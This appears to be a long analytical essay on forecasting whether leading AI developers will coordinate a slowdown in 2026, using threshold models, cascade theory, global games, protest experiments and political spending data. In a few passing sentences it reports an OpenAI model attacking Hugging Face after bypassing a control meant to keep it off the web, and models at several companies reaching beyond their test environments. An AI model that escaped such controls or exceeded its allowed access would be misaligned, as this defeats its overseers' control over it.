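AI systems can now give a second opinion on questions that no forecasting platform has asked. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) says that they equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, but lists conditional forecasts first among the remaining challenges. This is a serious limitation here because a threshold describes what a developer would do if enough others did the same. A system may be good at judging whether Google DeepMind will adopt a 60-day wait in 2027 but poor at judging whether it would do so if OpenAI did. Asking both questions is still worthwhile because a large gap between the answers would mean that, by the system's estimate, Google DeepMind is waiting for a rival to move.

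## Test the indicators against June to December 2026

The ratios behind the 4 percent estimate are judgments, and we have only one episode to test them against. In September 2026, the heads of four rival AI companies backed a slower pace on the same day, and the coalition seemed to cross its threshold. A forecaster can ask whether the five indicators pointed to this in August, and whether the coalition crossed a threshold at all.

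### From June to early September

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 4 | Anthropic publishes its conditional statement |
| June | The White House forces Anthropic to withdraw two models for a couple of weeks |
| Late July | OpenAI discloses the attack on Hugging Face |
| July 28 | Staff of competing developers publish "Pacing the Frontier" |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a larger model |
| September 8 | Coxon announces his resignation from Anthropic |
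| September 11 | Bloomberg reports that Altman told staff OpenAI was open to slowing |

The June withdrawal was brief, but it shows what the president can do. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) explains that officials feared users could get around the cybersecurity guardrails on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The officials used export control law because the United States has no safety law specific to AI.

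### September 12

Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time on Saturday, September 12. An hour later, Musk quoted it on X and agreed. Altman posted at 12:30 p.m., "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." Hassabis endorsed the essay's direction at 7 p.m. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports these times and notes that the four companies rarely agree on anything.

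Musk's agreement was surprising because he had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls for a slowdown, although he had signed the pause letter in 2023. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also indicated agreement, according to Garekar. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, dismissed the risks as overblown.

### OpenAI's postponed share offering

The same day, Fortune released an interview in which Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He called it "an ill-advised moment" to do so, given everything happening with safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Giving up a share offering that could have valued the company at $1 trillion looks like the kind of sacrifice that makes a statement credible.

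But OpenAI had probably decided on the delay for other reasons. The New York Times had reported in June that the company was leaning towards a 2027 offering. A top consideration then was that SpaceX's shares had jumped after its own offering and quickly tumbled. Markets were still unsettled in September. OpenAI wasn't short of money either, since by the end of the month it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, according to Basu. If the chance of a delay was 90 percent with the coalition near its threshold and 80 percent otherwise, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1.

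Altman's best argument for the delay is that OpenAI must be able to make decisions that go against its shareholders' interests. A private company can slow down without an immediate drop in its share price. The delay may therefore have made a later slowdown easier, even if OpenAI gave up little.

It also provides a small test of whether one company's restraint spreads to another. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, thought Altman's decision to delay the IPO left Amodei to decide how to respond. Anthropic went ahead with its own IPO, and by October 27 it had filed its registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

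### Sacks's challenge

Late that Saturday night, David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, it would show that their calls were a bid for regulatory capture (winning rules that hold back newer rivals) "or an election-season psyop". In another post, he told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" and suggested that they also feared lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

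Sacks was right about permission, but his test can't separate sincere companies from insincere ones, because a developer that would slow only if two rivals joined will keep going until they do, just like one that never meant to slow. The test works better for steps that a company would lose little by taking alone. On Sunday night Altman accepted part of the challenge by saying that OpenAI need not wait for an antitrust exemption to begin safety work. Anthropic went further on November 30, when it delayed a training run and adopted a 14-day wait without new legislation. The midterms had been four weeks earlier, so the move came too late to be useful as an election stunt. OpenAI had announced no comparable delay by early December.

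### Trump's opposition

President Trump rejected a slowdown within a day, telling reporters on Sunday that "whoever wins with AI wins". *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he allowed for guardrails but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that he said won't happen. On Monday he phoned Huang live on stage at a conference and called the fears a hoax. *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026) reports that he also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that only China was happy about the "SICK conspiracy" against AI. Vice President JD Vance was milder, acknowledging risks but saying that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

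Trump's objection is mostly about China, which suggests he would refuse to slow first. His remarks don't show what he would accept if China slowed too, which matters more for judging his threshold. The June withdrawal shows that he is willing to stop a model when he sees a specific danger.

The endorsements did reach Congress. On Sunday Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for decisive action to slow development, "as the CEOs have recently acknowledged". A legislator who cites executives as a reason to act probably found it easier to speak because of their statements. But Jeffries could have cited Coxon's warning instead, which was already in the news that weekend.

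### The White House accord

On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the name Trump now prefers for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Musk for xAI, Huang for Nvidia and Brockman for OpenAI. Mascellino lists four layers of control that the accord asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, and keep it from hacking other systems.
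2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this.

The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The four layers neither limit how fast a company may advance nor name a capability at which it must stop. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump described it only as "morally binding". Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the companies had already adopted several of the practices. The OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face had bypassed a control of this kind, which was meant to keep it off the web.

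Amodei called the accord "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. If the accord is a first step, its regular meetings and mention of possible future laws could lead to limits on the pace of AI development. If it is the administration's whole response, companies can cite it when asked what they did after September 12. The same day, OpenAI launched products designed to make AI more autonomous, including a personal assistant.

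Two weeks after four chief executives called for a slower pace, their companies signed a document that did not mention pace. This is weak evidence about the companies, because Trump was the host and had already rejected a slowdown. A joint statement the companies wrote without him would have been stronger evidence.

### Britain and China

On November 30, the day of Anthropic's delay and OpenAI's proposal, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of major economies in 2027 and plans to use it to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

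The G20 includes both the United States and China, so the compact could bring together the two governments that matter most. But none of its four subjects limits the pace of AI development, so a government could sign it and let its companies train models as fast as before. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, which makes an early British law less likely. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that other European governments had already said in September that halting AI was not an option.

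Hsiao also reports that Chinese state media called the proposed slowdown an American containment strategy. At the same time, Trump was saying that it helped China. China has a plausible reason for suspicion, because Amodei wants to preserve the American lead and keep export controls on chips, and an agreement to slow at current levels would leave China behind. Berkowitz observed that nobody in China seemed to be having a similar moment of doubt.

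China has shown more interest in other kinds of agreement. In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organization for cooperation on AI. A forecaster can count both as signs that China might sign something like the Manchester Compact. But neither involved China slowing its developers, and no Chinese official or company has publicly offered to do so since September 12.

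### What the indicators showed in August

| Indicator | Reading in August 2026 | Did it point to September 12? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' pledges | Anthropic expected to slow if rivals did; Altman had said the industry might have to pace itself | Yes for Amodei and Altman, weakly for Hassabis |
| Employee petitions | 1,324 names, with support from Anthropic and OpenAI | Yes for Amodei and Altman, no for Musk |
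| Bills | Proposals on testing, data centers and state laws | No |
| Polls | A majority worried about speed, but about 1 percent named technology as the top problem | No |
| Open letters | 134,015 names on the superintelligence statement | No |

The two indicators from inside the companies did best, which fits their place at the top of the ranking. Anyone who noticed the two men's support for the July statement should not have been surprised when both said in September that they favored pacing. The petition was misleading about Musk, because almost no one from xAI had signed it. The last three indicators had hardly changed in months.

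None of the five indicators pointed to a date. Pledges and petitions looked much the same on August 5 as on September 5, and a forecaster could reasonably have waited until 2027 for a public endorsement. OpenAI's larger training run even seemed to be evidence that the coalition was not near its threshold.

Comparing two hypothetical forecasters shows how strongly this success supports the indicators. Suppose that in August the first, who relied on the indicators, gave a 40 percent chance that all four men would publicly back a slower pace by December. The second ignored the indicators and gave a 15 percent chance. If the endorsements came, the first saw a 10 percent chance that the three leading developers would have a 60-day wait in force by early December, and the second saw a 3 percent chance. The endorsements came, but no such wait was in force by then. The first forecaster had given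 that combination a probability of 36 percent (0.4 × 0.9), and the second about 15 percent (0.15 × 0.97). The episode therefore favors the first forecaster by about 2.5 to 1.

If the first forecaster had treated endorsement as nearly the same as action, and put the chance of the wait at 50 percent, the advantage would have shrunk to about 1.4 to 1. That mistake would have erased most of the value of reading the indicators.

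Even 2.5 to 1 is generous, because the numbers were invented after the event. A fair test of an indicator would include every month in which the signs looked strong, not only the month in which it worked. One of those months is May 2023, when no slowdown followed the extinction statement.

### Whether the coalition crossed a threshold

The answer depends on which coalition and which action the forecaster chose beforehand.

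| Coalition and action | Position in early December 2026 | Threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of four large developers back a slower pace in public | All four did on September 12 | Yes |
| Three leading developers admit embedded evaluators | Anthropic has; OpenAI has promised to; Google signed the accord, which asks for an outside auditor or evaluator | Not yet |
| Three leading developers delay a training run | Anthropic has | No |
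| Three leading developers adopt a 60-day wait | None has; Anthropic waits 14 days | No |
| Developers agree on capability limits | OpenAI has proposed them; Anthropic objects to relying on perplexity | No |
| The US government backs a slower pace | The president opposes it | No |
| Congress passes a law that slows development | It has passed none | No |
| The United States and China slow together | Neither has offered to | No |

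The only clear yes is for praise, the action that requires the least sacrifice, so an executive will offer it with only a few others beside him. Talk can therefore increase a lot without any change in the rows below. The row for embedded evaluators is the most likely to change next, because OpenAI has made a public promise that outsiders can check.

Legislation also progressed less than the headlines suggested. Anthropic drafted its own bill, which leaked in October. Mowshowitz judged it not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. A company that wants to slow the industry can still propose a law that its natural allies won't support.

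### A cascade or a shared response

Thresholds can explain the order in which Amodei, Musk, Altman and Hassabis spoke on September 12. They would have spoken in that order if Amodei was willing to speak first, Musk after one other person had spoken, Altman after two and Hassabis after three. Each endorsement makes the next one safer, because critics find it harder to accuse four rivals of hype than one.

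But thresholds would explain any other order equally well. Four people can speak in 24 different orders, and for each one somebody could afterwards assign thresholds of zero to three that fit it.

Alternatively, all four may have been reacting to the same things, like Granovetter's people opening umbrellas in the rain. All four knew about the faster progress and the attack on Hugging Face that had changed Amodei's mind. They also faced the same political pressure. Coxon's posts had alarmed the public, legislators were urging the House speaker to keep members in session to act on AI, and the midterms were 51 days away. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, each leader would have backed a slower pace even if the others had kept quiet.

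Someone who only counts endorsements can't tell these readings apart, since both produce four in a short time. The exact timing helps a little. If each of the four had independently picked a random moment to speak in the week after Coxon's resignation, the chance of all four falling within nine hours would be about 1 in 1,700. The essay clearly prompted the other three statements, and their wording confirms it, since each referred to Amodei or the essay. It is still uncertain whether the three would have said something similar within a few weeks anyway.

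For Altman, the answer is almost certainly yes. Earlier that week, he had told employees that OpenAI might slow down and hoped to coordinate with other developers. Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026) dates the Bloomberg report of those remarks to Friday, September 11. He gave Fortune the interview about the share offering the same day. In the days before the essay, OpenAI's chief scientist had also said that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed. Altman looks like the third to join if the timeline starts at 10 a.m. on Saturday, but he could be the first if it starts on Monday.

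Hassabis had said in January that he would advocate a pause if everyone else paused, so approving of an essay in September required little change in his position. Musk's agreement is the best candidate for a real cascade effect, because nothing in August suggested that he would join. But xAI's models trailed those of the three leaders, and a company that is behind gains if the leaders slow down. Musk could therefore have agreed for reasons that had little to do with how many others had spoken.

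The four may also have talked beforehand. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Altman suggested on Friday that a coordinated plan might be coming soon. If the companies had been negotiating, a cascade could have happened in private during August or early September, and the public would have seen only the announcement.

### Observations that would separate the two readings

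**The order of joining** is useful only if someone predicts it. Based on the evidence in August, a forecaster would probably have expected Amodei to join first, then Altman, Hassabis and Musk. Leaving out Musk, that prediction was right, but a random guess at the order of three people is right one time in six. The hour at which each person joined is also a poor measure of reluctance. Seven in the evening in Washington is midnight in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and Hassabis may simply have been busy that Saturday. The order in which companies adopt a burdensome rule over several months would be much more informative.

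**Private contacts** could show why each person spoke. A message from Hassabis declining to speak until OpenAI did would be strong evidence of a threshold. A draft statement he wrote before seeing the essay would favor the shared response, while a draft edited by all four would show a joint plan. Such records may come out through lawsuits or congressional investigations. Until then, the executives' own accounts need some caution, because antitrust law gives them a reason to play down any contact.

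**Companies that didn't join** are also evidence. If incidents drove the endorsements, companies that had suffered one should have been the most likely to endorse a slower pace. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments. Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace, but neither Berkowitz nor Garekar listed Zuckerberg as agreeing. Musk and Hassabis did agree, although coverage of the accord mentions no such disclosure by their companies. This pattern fits poorly with the idea that incidents alone drove the endorsements. Political pressure, which fell on all of these companies, remains a possible explanation.

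**Costly action afterwards** matters most for a forecast. In a cascade, one company's sacrifice makes the next more willing to make its own, so companies should keep acting even in months when nothing new alarms them. If they were only responding to the same alarm, their interest should fade as the alarm does. Eleven weeks after the essay, Anthropic delayed a training run and said that no incident had prompted it. That counts against the idea that the calls for pacing were a brief panic. But if Anthropic's steps were the start of a cascade, OpenAI or Google DeepMind should follow with something similar, and in early December it was too soon to tell whether they would.

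The evidence so far suggests that Altman, and probably Hassabis, were willing to endorse a slower pace as part of a shared response, and that the essay determined when they said so. A real cascade remains possible only in Musk's case. For the 60-day wait, the September endorsements together warrant a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which is too small to move the estimate from 4 percent.

The two readings also imply different predictions for 2027. If expectations about rivals hold the companies back, a 14-day wait at Google DeepMind should raise the chance of one at OpenAI within weeks. If the companies respond mainly to events, the next serious accident will matter more than anything a rival does. The cleanest test would be a month in which one company adopts a waiting period and the others have no accident, election or new bill to respond to. A forecaster could write down now the probability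 that a second company would follow within 60 days, perhaps 30 percent under the first reading and 5 percent under the second.

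## What announcing a near threshold does to those deciding whether to join

If companies hold back because of what they expect from their rivals, a report that a slowdown is close could change what they do. On July 30, 2026, two days after the employees' statement appeared, Axios reported that momentum for an AI pause or pacing mechanism had reached "a historic tipping point". Its main evidence was the 1,200 signatures, the summer's security incidents, and Altman's remark that OpenAI had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

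The tipping-point claim adds almost nothing as a forecast, and for the question about a 60-day wait it should get a likelihood ratio of 1. Axios didn't specify which companies would slow, by how much or by when, and anyone who had read the employees' statement already had most of the evidence. A day earlier, Fortune had reported that the signers included Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. Those names are more useful to a forecaster than the word "historic", which Axios uses freely. *Two hours that changed AI* (2026), which Axios published ten weeks earlier, described one afternoon's announcements as a "historic news cycle".

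The people who could slow AI also read the news. An executive who reads that the industry has reached a tipping point may expect more rivals to join, and may act on that even if the report was wrong.

### Expectations and thresholds

An announcement can change people's expectations of how many others will take part, which moves the coalition towards or away from a fixed tipping point. It can also change people's thresholds, which moves the tipping point.

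Suppose 100 actors have thresholds that follow a bell curve with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 15. The tipping point, the unstable solution of F(x) = x, is about 34. At first everyone expects nobody to join, and almost nobody does. Then an announcement makes everyone expect 36 participants. The table shows how many actors take part in each later round as they adjust to the previous result.

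| Effect on thresholds | Tipping point | Expected | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 36 | 39 | 49 | 72 | 98 |
| Every threshold rises by 3 | 39 | 36 | 32 | 23 | 9 | 1 |

If thresholds stay the same, the announcement starts a self-sustaining rise in participation, but if it also raises every threshold by 3, the same expected turnout is too low and participation dwindles.

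The tipping point rises by 5 although thresholds rise by only 3. Each person who now stays out would have helped to bring in others, so expectations must be higher to make up for the loss of both. For small changes, the tipping point moves s/(s − 1) times as far as the thresholds, where s is the slope of F at the tipping point. Here s is about 2.4, so the multiplier is about 1.7. An announcement that made everyone expect 36 would still succeed if it raised thresholds by 1, but not if it raised them by 2.

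The announcement might raise companies' thresholds for joining by making a slowdown look real. A company can promise to slow if its rivals do while assuming that it will never have to. Once newspapers report that a slowdown is close, its finance department works out the cost and its investors ask questions. Opponents may also make joining less attractive. But the announcement might lower thresholds if executives take it as a sign that well-informed people consider the danger serious.

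Some actors won't believe the announcement. If one in five ignores it and still expects nobody to join, only 32 take part in the first round with the original thresholds, and the rise in participation collapses. About 85 of the 100 have to believe the announcement for the rise to continue.

They don't have to be right, however. Nothing was under way before the announcement, so a report that 36 actors were about to join would have been baseless when it appeared, but four rounds later more than 36 had joined.

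### When people expect others to act

The example assumes that people become more willing to act as they expect more others to act. Economists call such actions strategic complements. When actions are strategic substitutes, people become less willing as they expect more others to act, like neighbors who would each clear snow from a shared path but hope that somebody else is already doing it. Announcing high participation then discourages people from joining.

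Granovetter's and Kuran's models assume complements, meaning that each person is more willing to join when they expect more others to join. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, tested that assumption on the democracy march that Hong Kong then held every July 1. A week before the 2016 march, they asked students at one university whether they planned to go and what share of the other students in the study they thought planned to. In fact, 17 percent planned to go. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two-thirds of their 1,234 students this figure, and two weeks after the march they asked all the students whether they had gone.

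| Student's original guess | Effect on how many others the student expected to march | Marched, not told | Marched, told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17% | Up 4.5 points | 3.5% | 1.4% |
| Above 17% | Down 9.5 points | 0.9% | 7.3% |

Students who learned that more of their peers planned to march than they had guessed became less likely to march, and those who learned that fewer did became more likely. Only 37 students marched, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Among those who had guessed too high, 18 of the 248 who were told their peers' plans marched, compared with one of the 113 who were not told. The evidence for the drop among those who had guessed too low is weaker, as it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

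People also don't always do what they plan. Seventeen percent planned to march but 3 percent did, perhaps partly because a bookseller who was to lead the march withdrew that morning, fearing for his safety. A forecast based on stated plans would have been almost six times the actual turnout. Developers' statements about slowing down are also plans, so announcing a near threshold based on them could overstate how many will join.

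Cantoni and colleagues found some support for three explanations of why expecting a large march might keep a student away. The student may feel unnecessary if the crowd will already be big enough to impress the government. Students also thought the authorities were more likely to crack down on a large march. And going to a small march is a better way to show friends one's commitment. The researchers expect this effect mainly in long-running movements that the authorities partly tolerate. In one-off attempts to overthrow a government, and in places where any protest is illegal, they expect the prospect of a large turnout to make people more likely to join.

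An experiment in Germany found both patterns. Before demonstrations by the far-right party AfD in Berlin in 2018 and Erfurt in 2019, researchers used Facebook advertisements to recruit 1,464 potential demonstrators, some of whom supported the AfD and others the left-wing counterprotests. Each person saw either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout on their own side (10,000 or 5,000 in Berlin, for example). The high forecast made AfD supporters about 6 percentage points less likely to say they would go, and supporters of the counterprotests about 6 points more likely.

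These are mostly intentions, because few people sent in the photographs that would have proved they had attended. The researchers' explanation, also tentative, is that the left-wing supporters knew more people who protested and were more likely to find protests fun, and that most of the public disapproved of the other side. Still, the experiment shows that a forecaster can't classify a whole type of action as a complement or a substitute, because the same kind of news about the same kind of event moved two groups in opposite directions.

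### When people learn what others think

Telling people what others approve of avoids one of the problems in Hong Kong, because one person's approval doesn't make another's unnecessary. In *Misperceived Social Norms*, Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) studied 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, in sessions of 30 men from the same area. In private, 87 percent agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. About three-quarters underestimated how many others in their session agreed.

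The researchers told half of the men the true number. All the men then chose between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of those who were not told, 23 percent chose the service, and telling men the number raised that share by 9 points. The increase came from men who had underestimated the support around them. Three to five months later, 16 percent of the wives of the men who were told had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6 percent of the other wives. The sample was too small to show whether more of the wives in the first group had found one. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students in Riyadh, largely confirmed that people underestimate this support.

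A similar correction could work among AI staff who wrongly think that few of their colleagues want to slow down. But if executives overestimate how willing their rivals are to slow down, an accurate announcement will make a slowdown less likely.

Axios wrote of momentum, which describes a trend, not a level. Sparkman and Walton (2017), in *Dynamic Norms Promote Sustainable Behavior, Even if It Is Counternormative*, tested whether such wording changes what people do. In one experiment, customers waiting at a café on Stanford's campus read either that some people "limit how much meat they eat" or that some people "are starting to" do so. Stanford News (2017) reported that 17 percent of the first group and 34 percent of the second ordered a meatless lunch. The researchers explain this as "preconformity", in which people adapt early to a norm they expect to become common.

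Later tests have been much less encouraging. *Developing a Scalable Dynamic Norm Menu-Based Intervention to Reduce Meat Consumption* (Sparkman, Weitz and colleagues, 2020) tested similar messages on menus. Vegetarian orders rose by 1 to 2.5 percentage points in three field experiments, though not always significantly, and fell in a fourth. *Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026) combined 79 studies of environmental behavior and found correlations of only 0.03 to 0.10. Even at 0.10, the message accounts for about 1 percent of the variation in what people do. *Social Norms and Charitable Giving* (Chapman, Spence and colleagues, 2026) found that information about norms had an effect only in published studies and in studies that were not preregistered.

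One reason may be that people don't notice the message. *Burdens of proof for dynamic norms interventions*, a review of this research, describes a test in workplace cafeterias in which only three of 155 customers interviewed could recall the message correctly. That is less of a problem with AI executives, who follow news about their rivals closely. The review also raises the possibility that people see such claims but don't believe them. An executive who talks to rivals directly has better grounds than a diner for doubting a headline about momentum.

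Some announcements give a probability. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2021) reports experiments in which forecasts of a candidate's chance of winning made people more certain of the result, confused many of them and reduced turnout. For example, a candidate forecast to get 52 percent of the vote, with a standard error of 2 points, has an 84 percent chance of winning, but someone who mistakes the 84 for a share of the vote will expect a landslide. In 2016, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70 to 99 percent chance of winning, according to Good Authority, a political science site.

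The evidence on turnout is less direct because it comes from an economic game, in which, according to Pew Research Center, very high and very low forecasts reduced voting. In a real election, people also vote out of duty or habit, but a decision about slowing AI may be closer to the game, since companies weigh costs and benefits more deliberately than most voters do. If a newspaper reported an 80 percent chance of a coalition, some executives might think that 80 percent of developers had agreed to join. Others might conclude that the coalition would succeed without them.

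### Developers, staff and legislators

How the announcement affects a developer's decision depends on whether the developer thinks the coalition still needs another member. Suppose there are five developers, and the risk falls only if at least three of them slow down. A developer loses 1 unit by slowing down, and if the risk falls, each of the five gains 3 units, whether or not it slowed.

| Rivals expected to slow | Outcome if it slows | Outcome if it races | Better choice |
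|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | −1 | 0 | Race |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | Slow |
| 3 or 4 | 2 | 3 | Race |

A developer should join if it hears that the coalition is one company short, but keep racing if it hears that the coalition is certain to succeed. A journalist could call either situation a tipping point.

With verification, a company that kept racing would end up with 0 instead of 3, because the others would soon resume. Developers who heard that the coalition was large would then want to join to keep it from collapsing.

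The same reasoning applies to the 60-day wait. If slowing the frontier takes all three leading companies, none of them can leave the work to the other two, so news that two are ready should make the third more willing to join. But Meta and xAI could win customers and narrow the gap while the leaders waited, so the same news might make them speed up.

News about one coalition can also affect another. In August, Axios reported that Sanders was urging the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause, and warning that Congress would act if they didn't. A company that believed him might slow down early to try to avoid a stricter law. Or it might wait for the law, because it would lose less by slowing down when its rivals had to as well. A report that Congress is close to acting could therefore delay the first voluntary step.

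How employees respond to such an announcement depends on whether signing a petition is risky. If it is, each new name makes the next signer safer, which gives others more reason to sign. If management approves, as it did at Anthropic and OpenAI in July, an employee mainly has to decide whether one more name matters. Someone who hears that 1,300 people have already signed may not bother. The approved petition resembles the Hong Kong march, which was a tolerated event in a long campaign.

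A refusal to work is like an attempt to overthrow a government in that both are riskier and less likely to succeed when few people take part. If three of 60 employees walk out, they will fail and may lose their jobs, but if 30 do, they could stop a training run. Employees should therefore become more willing to walk out as they expect more colleagues to join, at least until the walkout is large enough to succeed without them.

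Taking part once can also have lasting effects. In *Persistent Political Engagement*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020) gave randomly chosen Hong Kong students an indirect incentive to attend one protest. These students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. If an exaggerated report brought AI employees to a first meeting, and the meeting put them in touch with each other, its effects might likewise last.

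If a bill imposing a mandatory wait has 59 votes in the Senate, one short of the 60 needed to end debate, each undecided senator could decide whether it survives. If it has 65, several supporters from states where supporting it is politically risky can vote no without defeating it, and party leaders often let them. A campaigner who announces 65 votes for a controversial bill may therefore end up with 61. With a popular bill, members want to be on the winning side, as almost the whole House did in the vote on the Epstein files.

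### Why a public report outweighs its accuracy

Executives also have private information about the dangers of their own models and about what their rivals intend, and this information differs somewhat between companies. Economists study such situations with global games, which are coordination models where each actor has slightly different information.

In a standard global game without public news, a company on the borderline between slowing and racing can't tell whether its information is more or less favorable than everyone else's, so it treats every possible number of partners as equally likely. Suppose it gains 2 units by slowing if at least half of its rivals also slow, and loses 3 if fewer do. With a 50 percent chance of each, it would lose half a unit on average by slowing, so it races. If a public report raises the chance of enough partners to 70 percent, it would gain half a unit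 on average, so it slows. A private tip has less effect because it doesn't create common knowledge.

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, analyzed a related model in which actors want to make the right choice but also want to match each other. In that model, an actor gives a public report a weight of

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

Here α is the precision of the public report and β is the precision of the actor's private information, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. The number r, between 0 and 1, is the importance of matching others. If r is 0, the actor gives the report the weight its accuracy justifies, α / (α + β).

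Suppose each developer must choose how many days to wait before using a new model for research. Its own safety team thinks the risk justifies 20 days, while a widely read report recommends 60. The developer cares a lot about not waiting longer than its rivals, so r is 0.8.

| Precision of the report | Weight its accuracy justifies | Wait on that basis | Weight it gets | Wait chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
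| Same as the private research | 50% | 40 days | 83% | 53 days |
| A quarter of the private research | 20% | 28 days | 56% | 42 days |

The report influences the developer's decision more than its own safety team does, even when the report is much less reliable. This is reasonable, because the developer knows that its rivals have read the report and will move towards 60 days, but it knows much less about what their safety teams have told them.

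A mistake in a public report pushes every company in the same direction, while mistakes in private research partly cancel out. Morris and Shin found that more public information always helps when actors have no useful information of their own, but that it can help or harm when they do.

The effect reverses with substitutes. If r is −1 and the two sources are equally precise, actors give the report a weight of only 33 percent. They discount it because they expect everyone else to follow it, as a driver may avoid a route the radio has just recommended.

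The model probably overstates how much a newspaper headline influences the three leading developers, because it assumes that actors can't ask each other what they will do. Altman can call Amodei, within the limits that antitrust lawyers set. Employees at different companies and members of the public have fewer ways to check what others will do, so a headline should influence them more.

### False alarms

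A false announcement that the threshold is near can make the next one less credible. Suppose readers think a commentator is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful commentator announces a near threshold 90 percent of the time when it is near and 10 percent of the time when it isn't. A careless one announces it 90 percent of the time in both cases. To readers, the first announcement is then 1.8 times as likely if the threshold is near as if it isn't. If the announcement turns out to be false, readers lower the chance that the commentator is careful from 50 to 10 percent, and the ratio for the next announcement falls to 1.1.

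That loss of trust could stop a coalition that would otherwise have formed. In the example with 100 actors, suppose that everyone's threshold stays the same, but after one false alarm only 60 actors believe the next announcement of 36 participants. About 24 join, which is short of the tipping point of 34, and participation falls back to almost nothing.

A false announcement can also raise thresholds. A company that slowed down because it expected partners, then lost customers when none came, would want firmer proof the next time. Employees who signed a pledge to stop work and found themselves alone might not sign another.

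Weather warnings provide some evidence. In a 2009 study of tornadoes in the United States, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths and injuries in areas where more of the warnings had been false. People there have received many warnings and can see whether a tornado came. Claims that an AI coalition is near its threshold are rarer and much harder to check, so readers may take longer both to lose faith in them and to learn whom to trust.

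The July claim shows how hard such announcements are to check. In August, Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping", although OpenAI had paused some work. The September endorsements came six weeks after the claim, but no 60-day wait had followed by early December. Axios never specified the coalition, the action or the date, so supporters can say the claim came true and skeptics can call it a false alarm. Claims this vague can't be proved wrong, so even a careful commentator can't earn trust by making them.

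A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecaster, because even a precise announcement can look false when it was true. If a coalition near its threshold has a 40 percent chance of producing a 60-day wait in time, then 60 percent of correct announcements that it is near will not be followed by such a wait in time. And if companies respond to the announcement itself, their response may make a false announcement come true or a true one fail.

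## Allow for opponents and choose how to publish

A report that the threshold is near also reaches people who want the coalition to fail. Political opponents can spend money to defeat the coalition, developers can finish training runs before a limit takes effect, and governments can offer a weaker scheme instead. Anyone who publishes an estimate should allow for these reactions, though the evidence for some is much better than for others.

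### Opponents' spending

The largest network opposing strict AI rules in the 2026 midterms was Leading the Future, a group of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. It had spent $28.4 million by mid-October (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). By then, groups and donors who favor regulation had spent $48 million (Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*).

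Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors. That total overstates what opponents of regulation had to spend, because it includes money from Anthropic, which backs Public First, the main network in favor of stronger safeguards.

Leading the Future reported no new donations between July and September, even though Axios declared a tipping point and four chief executives backed a slower pace that quarter. This suggests that news of a slowdown did not prompt opponents to give more. Brockman also withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries but had put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general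 election races.

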